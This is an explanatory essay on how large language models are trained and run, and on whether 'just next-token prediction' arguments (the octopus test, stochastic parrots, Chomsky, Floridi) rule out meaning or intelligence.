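# Does next-token prediction rule out intelligence? Mechanism and capability in arguments about language models

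## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Such programs are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write essays and computer code and solve problems in advanced mathematics, and people disagree about whether any of this is intelligence. One common argument holds that it cannot be, because the program only predicts the next piece of text, and does so by multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). That description is roughly accurate, but it combines separate facts about how engineers train the program and how it runs afterwards. The argument looks stronger or weaker depending on which of these facts it relies on.

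### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words. Text in other languages is split more finely. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Each token has an index number, which the program replaces with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the token inside the network.

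These lists then pass through a neural network, which is made of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Without that function, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. The network finally outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary.

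The scores can be any numbers at all, so the program has to convert them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The name for this rule is softmax. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "The soup is too" the network gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Score | e to that power | Probability | Loss if this token was correct |
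|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| cold | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| loud | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The last column matters only in training. The program now picks a token. It can take the most probable one or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case "hot" comes up about two times in three. It adds the token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", and once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

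A chatbot uses the same loop to produce its reply. The text it continues consists of the developer's instructions followed by the user's question. If the chatbot can search the web, it requests a search by generating tokens, and other software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model's weights don't change during this process.

### What training changes

A network with random weights produces useless scores. To train it, engineers feed in the beginning of an existing text and compare the network's probabilities with the token that came next. They measure the error with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If "hot" was correct, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If "loud" was correct, it is 2.41. The loss would be zero if the network gave the correct token a probability of 1.

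Calculus then shows which way to change each score. For this loss, the slope for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was the correct one. With "hot" correct, the slopes are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so to lower the loss, the score for "hot" must rise and the other two must fall. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the probability of "hot" would rise to 0.77 and the loss would fall to 0.26. Training can change the scores only by changing the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers don't write in any rules of grammar or facts about the world, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the weights have come to encode.

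Guessing one token at a time may look like a smaller task than modelling whole texts. Mathematically the two are the same, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the continuation "all the" in the example above has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This holds exactly for any probability distribution over texts, though a particular network may not compute all the factors well. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the token losses in a document add up to the negative logarithm of the document's probability. Lowering the average loss per token therefore makes whole documents more probable under the model.

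### Shannon's predictions by hand

The idea is much older than chatbots. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) treated written language as a source that picks symbols one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. To make a sample text, he picked a random word in a book, opened the book at another page, read until that word appeared, and wrote down the word after it. He then turned to a new page and repeated the search with the word he had just written down. One sample begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Stretches of four or more words read like normal English, but the whole is meaningless. This procedure is the generation loop with a single word of context. Shannon would have liked to use more context but found that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

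*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) tested how well people predict text. One person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, hearing the right letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 correct. A subject who knew the previous hundred letters was right on the first guess 80 times in 100, whereas the best strategy without context, always guessing a space, succeeds about 18 times in 100. Shannon attributed this success to speakers' implicit knowledge of the language, including its idioms and grammar. He estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit of uncertainty per letter, the same as a fair coin toss, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. His measure is an average of the same negative logarithm now used as the training loss, taken to base 2.

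### The transformer

Searching a book fails for long contexts because most sequences of ten or twenty words have never occurred before. A neural network computes its prediction, so it can produce one even for new text. The standard design for large language models is the transformer, and its distinctive component is attention. At each layer, for each token, the network computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes information from them into that token's list of numbers, in proportion to their relevance. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention can link "it" to "class". Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. One head may link verbs to their subjects while another tracks pronouns. Between rounds of attention, a small network transforms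 each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to compute the scores for the next token. Current models can process contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens this way.

### Pretraining and post-training

Engineers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in web pages, books and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, puts this stage at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens of specialised material, and on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle.

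The result is a base model, which continues text and is not reliably good for much else. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is quite a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises look like that.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts its techniques into three groups:

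- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example requests with good responses, and counts the loss only on the response.
- Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People, or other models, judge which of two responses is better, and training makes the better sort more probable.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes attempts, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeed.

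The balance among these has shifted quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, needed about 10,000 example responses, a second model trained to score answers as human judges would, and reinforcement learning against those scores. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert reports that the scale of post-training has grown dramatically since. In a newer recipe, developers use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train a single student model to match the specialists. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Developers also order the stages differently. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 had reinforcement learning last, Apertus 1.5 had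 it before preference tuning, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no example responses.

Researchers have not settled how much of a model's final ability comes from post-training. Lambert has described post-training as drawing out abilities that the base model already has, but he now expects this to be true only for lighter recipes, not for the frontier models that get the most computation.

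Reinforcement learning complicates the phrase "next-token predictor". A fully trained assistant still produces one probability per token and runs the same loop, but the training target has changed. In pretraining, the correct next token is the one in the document, whereas reinforcement learning has no correct token, only a reward for the response as a whole. After enough reinforcement learning, a probability of 0.67 on "hot" is no longer an estimate of how often human writers would put "hot" there. It is closer to the rate at which this system will choose the word, given what earned rewards in training.

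### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model generates and then uses as input before giving its answer. It began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in front of a question, and the models produced similar steps of their own. Models now do this by default because their developers train them to, using reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

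One of Jurafsky and Martin's sample problems shows what the extra text is for. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February, and the task is to work out how many cups he needs. A model that answers at once must get to "90" in a single run of the network. A model that uses chain of thought first writes that the months have 31, 31 and 28 days, that this makes 90 days, and that two half cups make one cup a day. Each result is then part of the text, so every later run of the network can use it. The loop is the same as before, but the model goes through it more times before it answers.

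### Objective, mechanism and capability

People who say a language model "only predicts the next token" may be describing its training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. They may instead be describing its mechanism, the process inside the trained system that produces its behaviour, or making a claim about its capability, meaning what it can reliably do, however it does it. Mechanism is the hardest of these terms to define, because we can describe the same process at several levels. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers of science use the word for an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon. In a neural network, the components could be single multiplications or larger parts that do an identifiable job, such as finding the subject of a verb.

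Linguists have a test sentence that shows how the three differ. It begins "The keys to the cabinet", and the verb comes next. The objective rewards a high probability on "are" but doesn't determine how the network arrives at it. One network might match the verb to the nearest noun, which works for many sentences but gives "is" for this one. Another might match the verb to its subject, "keys". Both networks could be trained on the same loss, use the same sort of arithmetic, and output next-token probabilities. But their mechanisms differ at the level that matters for grammar, and as a result so do their capabilities.

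Knowing a model's training objective is not enough to know what the model can do. Millière and Buckner object to arguments that treat the learning objective as "a complete description of what that system does". A good test score is also not enough to show how a model produces its answers. On a test containing only sentences like "The keys are", where the nearest noun is the subject, a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun would get the same score as one that matches it to the subject.

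## The argument that predicting words cannot amount to intelligence

The argument usually has two premises: a language model only predicts the next token from patterns in text, and predicting tokens, however well, is not enough for intelligence. If both are true, it follows that a language model is not intelligent. But the writers whom people cite for this conclusion are not all writing about intelligence. Some argue that language models lack meaning, others that they lack understanding, explanation or intelligence itself. People tend to quote all of these as a single claim, although evidence against one may not be evidence against another.

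### Meaning and the octopus

The most detailed version comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), argue that a system cannot learn meaning if it trains only on linguistic form. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

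M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to convey or get done. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

Listeners do this using standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same across uses. Often that isn't enough. Someone who hears "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera" has to work out from the situation that a Napoleon is a pose with one hand inside the coat.

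A language model is trained only on expressions. The data doesn't contain the intents or standing meanings, so on this view the model has no way to learn how expressions relate to them. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

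How long O can keep this up depends on what A wants to talk about. Much of the islanders' conversation was small talk, which O could probably manage. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that these words appear in similar places to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A gives the reply its meaning. Then a bear attacks. A has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when the two linguists gave it a similar plea.

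Another of their thought experiments involves no conversation. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous, and they argue that it is ridiculous because the training data left out what is being tested.

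They also accept an exception. Real Java code includes unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce. A learner that could recognise and interpret these tests would have partial access to what the code means. The same goes for text paired with photographs, and for reading exercises that label how one passage relates to another. Their thesis covers only systems trained solely to predict strings of text. That describes pretraining, but not preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

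### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Most of the paper is about the harm that large language models may do, including environmental damage, prejudices picked up from training data too large to document, and the spread of fluent text for which nobody is accountable. The phrase appears in an explanation of why people mistake a model's output for communication. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning".

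This claim goes further than the octopus argument. According to the paper, a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. The paper's reasons are that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine cannot do so. The text seems coherent because readers automatically form a partial picture of the author and of what the author wants to say, even when there is no author.

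*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also denies understanding on experimental grounds. It says that when models do well on comprehension tests, "no actual language understanding is taking place", and that careful changes to the test data can show this. The evidence was real, but it concerned BERT, a Google model from 2018. According to Bender and Koller, Niven and Kao found in 2019 that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension by relying on particular words that tended to go with the right answer. Its score fell to chance when negated versions of the items were added to the test. McCoy and colleagues found something similar in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on the words the sentences shared, and it did worse than chance on examples where that shortcut fails.

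The three things that the text supposedly lacks differ in how anyone could check for them. Researchers can investigate whether a network contains a model of the world by studying its internal workings. Communicative intent is harder to check for. A footnote in the paper suggests recognising it by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. By that test, the answer could change without any change to the model, for instance if a company accepted responsibility for its chatbot's statements.

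Bender has sometimes put the point more strongly. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that Bender said in a November 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. This would be wrong as an estimate of how often models are right, since a model's answer depends on the question, unlike a Magic 8 ball's. It makes better sense as a claim that nothing in the process aims at the truth, so a correct answer is a kind of accident.

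Bender and Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, both returned to the phrase in 2026, Bender in a post called "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and Mitchell in one called "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". Mitchell's title rejects a statement that the 2021 paper never made, since the paper's definition covers language models, not AI in general. Salvaggio (2026), who links to both posts in a sentence-by-sentence reading of the original passage, thinks the gap between what the paper claims and what people say it claims has become disorienting. Salvaggio takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and concedes that this may not be quite what the authors meant. On this reading, the three denials are about what the text is based on, not about everything in the surrounding software. Salvaggio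 finds the denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies now train models on human feedback to suit an imagined reader.

### Explanation and moral thinking

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), a New York Times essay, argues that machine learning offers description and prediction but not explanation, because it posits no causes or physical laws. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens ("The apple falls") or predict it ("The apple will fall if I open my hand"). To explain it, they have to say what would have happened otherwise and why, for example, that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. The essay calls the ingredients of explanation "the mark of true intelligence".

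They connect this with the linguist Noam Chomsky's long-held view that children learn a grammar quickly and from little data because an innate universal grammar restricts which languages they can learn. A language model has no such restriction. According to the essay, it learns real languages and languages no human could acquire with equal ease, and it can learn that the earth is flat as readily as that it is round. The objection is that the model can learn too much. On this view, a mind that rules nothing out in advance cannot tell the possible from the impossible, and so never reaches an explanation.

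The essay applies the same reasoning to ethics, arguing that true intelligence limits its own creativity with moral principles. When Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, the program summarised arguments on each side and said that as an AI it had no personal perspective. The essay calls this "the moral indifference born of unintelligence".

Chomsky and colleagues mix two kinds of criticism. They say that the differences between these programs and human minds leave the programs with "ineradicable defects", and that the programs' predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". Both claims are forecasts that later models could disprove. But Chomsky and colleagues also consider programs that correctly predict the motion of physical bodies without using Newton's laws, and say that this kind of prediction, "even when successful, is pseudoscience", so greater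 accuracy could not answer this second criticism.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes the most sweeping denial, even though he also concedes the most about what models can do. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that they process text with extraordinary success, often in a way that people can't tell from human work, while "lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". He finds the comparison with parrots only partly helpful, because models restructure what they have learned into new text rather than simply repeating it. He lists failures, including invented information and occasional mistakes in elementary logic and simple mathematics, but his thesis doesn't depend on them.

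Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for a later talk by Floridi, describes AI systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. It calls this "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence", where agency means acting effectively. If the two have been decoupled, a model that solves a hard problem is an example of the thesis. To use the solution as a counterexample, a critic would first have to argue that solving such a problem takes intelligence.

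### From meaning to intelligence

Each of these texts fits the pattern of two premises and a conclusion, but with different contents:

| Text | Premise about the model | Premise about what more is needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | It learns from linguistic form alone | Meaning links form to intents outside language, and form alone does not reveal the link | It has not learned meaning |
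| *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | It combines linguistic forms by probability | Communication takes an intent and some grasp of the world and the reader | Its text communicates nothing, and it does not understand language |
| Chomsky and colleagues | It finds correlations and outputs what is probable | True intelligence explains by causes and reasons from moral principles | It lacks true intelligence |
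| Floridi | It acts successfully without understanding or reasoning | Successful action is not enough for intelligence | It is an agent without intelligence |

Only the last two conclude anything about intelligence. The first two would need a further premise to do so, that nothing is intelligent unless it grasps meaning. Bender and Koller remark that people have long seen meaning and understanding as key to intelligence, but their own argument is only about meaning. The extra premise is open to doubt. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist and a critic of these arguments, defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across many environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. Gilestro notes that a sceptic could accept that a model is intelligent in this sense and still deny that it understands.

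Bender would not supply the missing premise either. In *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. In Bender's account, it was a marketing term from the start, applied to a mixed list of research problems. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender says that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that the common name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This description is fair for the list as a whole but less accurate for a chatbot that both translates and writes code.

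Bender also argues that attempts to define AI by comparison with people fail because human intelligence is itself "an ill-defined concept", with roots in race science and in the idea that one number can sum up a person's cognitive abilities. If that is right, denying that language models are intelligent is no clearer than asserting it, and anyone who cites Bender to support the denial has to supply their own definition of intelligence.

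### The limit claim

Two scenes in the octopus story support different conclusions. When the bear attacks, O fails at the task itself, and A would notice if the bear didn't eat her first. When A describes the catapult, O's reply does its job, and the verdict that O understood nothing depends entirely on how O produced it. The bear scene is an example of the limit claim, which says that a next-token predictor, because of how it works, cannot do certain things that intelligence does. In full, the argument goes:

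1. A language model learns only by predicting the next token in text. (Factual)
2. A system that learns only in this way never acquires a certain resource, such as a link between words and things or a grasp of causes. (Factual)
3. Certain tasks are impossible without that resource. (Factual)
4. Therefore a language model cannot do those tasks.
5. A system that cannot do those tasks is not intelligent. (Conceptual)
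6. Therefore a language model is not intelligent.

The developer's training records are enough to establish the first premise for a base model. Post-training adds human judgements and rewards for solving problems, so the premise as stated is false for a chatbot. A defender can restrict the argument to base models, as Bender and Koller in effect do, or show that post-training does nothing to supply the missing resource. Chomsky and colleagues need the second defence because ChatGPT is their main example.

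The second premise is much harder to establish because it covers every possible system of this kind. A particular model's failure shows that it lacks the resource, but doesn't rule out that a larger or better-trained model could have it. The premise needs a proof from stated assumptions about the text and the learner. Bender and Koller offer an argument of this type when they say that in data consisting only of form "there is not sufficient signal" to learn meaning. Whether the signal is sufficient depends on how much text reveals about the world its writers were describing. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as something outside language doesn't settle this, since one thing can carry plenty of information about another.

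The third premise requires ruling out other ways of doing the task. Bender and Koller argue that O could not keep up its side of the conversation indefinitely without learning meaning, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument works if memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning, but it leaves open whether O could learn general rules that produce suitable replies to new messages without grasping meaning as they define it.

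The conceptual premise requires a definition of intelligence, or at least a reason why these tasks are essential to it, and it must not exclude people. Gilestro asks critics for a criterion that would be equally good evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Designing a weapon from two sticks during a bear attack may be a poor criterion, because many intelligent people would fail it.

If a language model does one of the tasks reliably, then step 4 is false, and so is at least one of the three factual premises, though the result alone doesn't show which. Bender and Koller discuss a case of this kind. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever matched those that learn from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that form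 alone cannot teach meaning. But they add that it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

The second reading keeps the premise about learning and drops the one about the task. That is legitimate, and for translation it might be right. But the same reply can be given for every task a model masters. Someone who always gives it no longer holds that there is anything a language model cannot do, and is making a claim only about how it does things.

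### The process claim

The process claim says that a next-token predictor is not intelligent whatever it can do, because of how it does it. The argument for it is shorter:

1. A language model produces all its output by computing probabilities for the next token and choosing among them. (Factual)
2. This process involves no understanding, communicative intent or causal reasoning. (Factual, once someone has defined these terms)
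3. However well a system performs, it is intelligent only if its behaviour comes from a process that involves them. (Conceptual)
4. Therefore a language model is not intelligent, whatever it can do.

None of these steps depends on how well a model performs. A model could prove a new theorem without contradicting any of the four. This explains why some critics acknowledge a model's success but don't count it as evidence of intelligence. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a model that handles form well enough to "cheat its way through" tests of understanding, and Floridi accepts that models can produce output people can't distinguish from their own.

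The first premise is true of current chatbots, including those with extensive post-training, since they all write by the same loop. It doesn't establish the second premise, and critics call that inference a fallacy. A network that matches a verb to the nearest noun and a network that finds the verb's subject both output next-token probabilities. To show that a model does no causal reasoning, researchers would have to say what such reasoning would look like inside a network and then fail to find it there. Performance can also be indirect evidence. If a model succeeds at something that would be close to impossible without tracking causes, then it probably tracks them, which is evidence against the second premise. New abilities can therefore weaken that premise, but only through what they show about the model's internal process.

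No experiment on a language model could establish the conceptual premise. Its defenders usually rely on thought experiments such as John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a system gives perfect answers but intuitively seems to understand nothing. A theory of intelligence that explained why the process matters would support the premise better. The theory would also have to show that human thought involves the required process, because otherwise the premise would disqualify people too.

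Gilestro thinks that many sceptics assume their conclusion. On this view, Floridi's thesis in particular is true by definition unless someone defends the definitions by a standard that evidence could fail to meet. Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds, but grants that an objection to how a system works can still be a good one. A defender of the process claim could meet this demand by describing a mechanism that would count as intelligent if researchers found it in a network, without naming a test of performance. Chomsky and colleagues go some way towards this, because they say what explanation consists of. An accountability test for communicative intent does not describe such a mechanism, because researchers could not find accountability in a network's weights.

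## What follows from calling a system "just" linear algebra or prediction

People who call a language model "just" linear algebra or "just" a next-token predictor are describing what the program does and claiming that it does nothing more. Their evidence usually concerns only the description. The linear algebra description is also incomplete, because language models use nonlinear operations too.

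### Why linear algebra is not enough

A linear layer is one without the nonlinear function, so it only computes weighted sums, usually with a constant added. Two such layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the first turns x into 2x + 1, and the second triples whatever it receives and adds 4, together they turn x into 3(2x + 1) + 4, or 6x + 7. A single layer could have done that. The same holds for matrices:

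W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the layers' matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The right-hand side has one matrix and one list of constants, like a single layer, so a hundred linear layers can compute only what one can.

A single linear layer can't compute some very simple functions. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Short film reviews can follow this pattern. "Good" is favourable, "bad" is unfavourable, and "not" reverses either, so a review is unfavourable if it contains exactly one of "not" and "bad", and favourable otherwise. A linear rule has to give "not" the same effect whatever word comes next. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook on deep learning, makes the general point that a linear model can't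 capture any interaction between two inputs.

The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* prove that adding a yes-or-no threshold at the end doesn't help. Suppose a unit computes w₁a + w₂b + c from inputs a and b, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more. When both inputs are 0, the total is c, so c must be negative. When only one input is 1, the total is w₁ + c or w₂ + c, and both of these must be zero or more. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is then also zero or more, so w₁ + w₂ + c is at least −c, which is positive. But w₁ + w₂ + c is the total when both inputs are 1, which must be negative, so no weights meet all four conditions.

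One nonlinear function is enough to solve the problem. Relu (short for rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The textbook's network computes relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1):

| a | b | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second relu is zero unless both inputs are 1, so the formula subtracts something only in that case. The small network in each layer of a transformer contains similar nonlinear functions. Attention is nonlinear too, because it applies softmax and then multiplies the results by other quantities computed from the same text.

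Trained models can rely on these functions less than the textbooks suggest, which gives the sceptic some support. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) took six small models with up to 2.8 billion weights and replaced the small network in one layer at a time with its best linear approximation. He measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the least damaging replacement raised it by 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's network raised it by 513% and wrecked the model. The damage also accumulates as more networks are replaced. After brief retraining, GPT-2 Medium recovered its original score with five of its 24 small networks replaced, but with twelve replaced it was still 72% worse. Balogh did not change the attention layers, so even the most heavily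 edited model was not linear.

"Linear algebra" therefore describes most of the arithmetic but not the whole network. A sceptic can amend the claim to "just linear algebra and some simple nonlinear functions", which is true but rules out much less. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of course notes, explains that a network with one layer of nonlinear units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. The network may need an enormous number of units, and training may not find the right weights, but the ingredients themselves don't rule out any continuous function.

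### From "it does X" to "it does only X"

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the second step the "Just an X" fallacy. Their examples include Cal Newport, who wrote in The New Yorker that ChatGPT's brilliance is the result of "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", and Gary Marcus, who called language models little more than "autocomplete on steroids". They point out that nobody would accept the same step elsewhere. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars.

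The banknote is a risky example for them, though, because it has value only through how people treat it, and nothing in the fibres would reveal this. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* says roughly the same about a model's text, that it has meaning only because readers give it meaning. A better example is something whose abilities come from how its own parts work together.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some cognitive capacity merely because its operations can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They say the relevant question is whether the system's operations, suitably organised, can carry out the same processes as a mind.

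Their other example is the brain. Brain cells send each other electrical and chemical signals, and a cell fires when the combined signals reaching it are strong enough. No single cell understands English. If the "just" argument were sound, brains couldn't think, because they are just electrochemical signalling. That description of brains is true but the conclusion is false, so the form of the argument is invalid. This objection doesn't depend on brains and language models being alike, and it isn't evidence that language models are intelligent. A sceptic can still reply that brains have something models lack, but that is a new argument, and the sceptic has to specify what models lack.

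In his February 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this habit "the religion of Justaism", whose followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" function approximator. He complains that they conflate two questions, what AI will be able to do and whether it truly thinks. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that in that case it won't change civilization, it will "only seem-to-change it". This is a good answer to anyone who expects a system that only seems to think to have no real effects. It doesn't refute the process claim, because defenders of that claim can accept all of those effects.

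In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) distinguish the objection "it's just a next-token predictor" from the objection "it's just a machine". They argue that the first assumes a simple training objective can only produce a simple system, and they answer it with a comparison to evolution. They add that some prominent theories hold that the brain itself works by predicting its inputs, so anyone who thinks prediction is too simple an objective for cognition should say what follows for people if those theories are right. In response to the second objection, they agree that machines lack cognition if cognition is human by definition. They consider that definition unhelpful, because biologists learned a good deal by applying to animals terms once reserved for people.

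The rebuttal is narrower than it may sound. Hussain and colleagues don't define cognition or intelligence, or argue that language models have either. They also exempt Bender and Koller, and John Searle, from the charge of justaism. That seems right. Bender and Koller's octopus argument may fail, but unlike a justaist, they say what the octopus is missing and why more text wouldn't supply it.

### Levels of description

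The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full understanding of an information-processing system takes three kinds of account. One states the problem that the system solves. Another gives the steps and internal representations by which it solves the problem. The last describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies this scheme to transformers. For the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", the accounts might look like this:

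| Level | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Give a high probability to the token that comes next | Finish the sentence grammatically |
| Steps | Perhaps find the subject and check whether it is plural | Perhaps find the subject and check whether it is plural |
| Parts | Matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, run on chips | Electrochemical signals between neurons |

"Next-token predictor" belongs in the top row and "matrix multiplication" in the bottom row. Engineers know that both descriptions apply because they chose the training objective and wrote the software. Neither phrase describes the middle row, where any reasoning the model does would be. Both apply equally well to a network that finds the subject and to one that uses the nearest noun.

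Sceptics often treat a description in the top or bottom row as if it ruled out one in the middle. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) says that a reasoning model is still a token completion model, since its reasoning is "implemented using the token completion mechanism itself". This is correct, but it doesn't rule out reasoning, just as a child who does long division with pencil marks is still dividing. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the same confusion of levels, arguing that the process that shaped a system need not resemble what goes on inside it.

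Calling a model "just" linear algebra or prediction does even less to undermine claims about its capabilities. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment on how a model's stated confidence and the length of its explanations vary with test conditions. It answers the next-token objection by comparing the model to a thermostat. A thermostat is "just" a bimetallic strip, but anyone can measure and repeat its response to temperature, and knowing how the strip bends doesn't make that response less reliable.

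### Why stop at tokens?

If we should always prefer a simpler description to a richer one, we should reject "next-token predictor" too. The hardware performs arithmetic on numbers, and only the software's conventions connect those numbers with words. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why nobody says that a language model is just a number cruncher and doesn't predict words.

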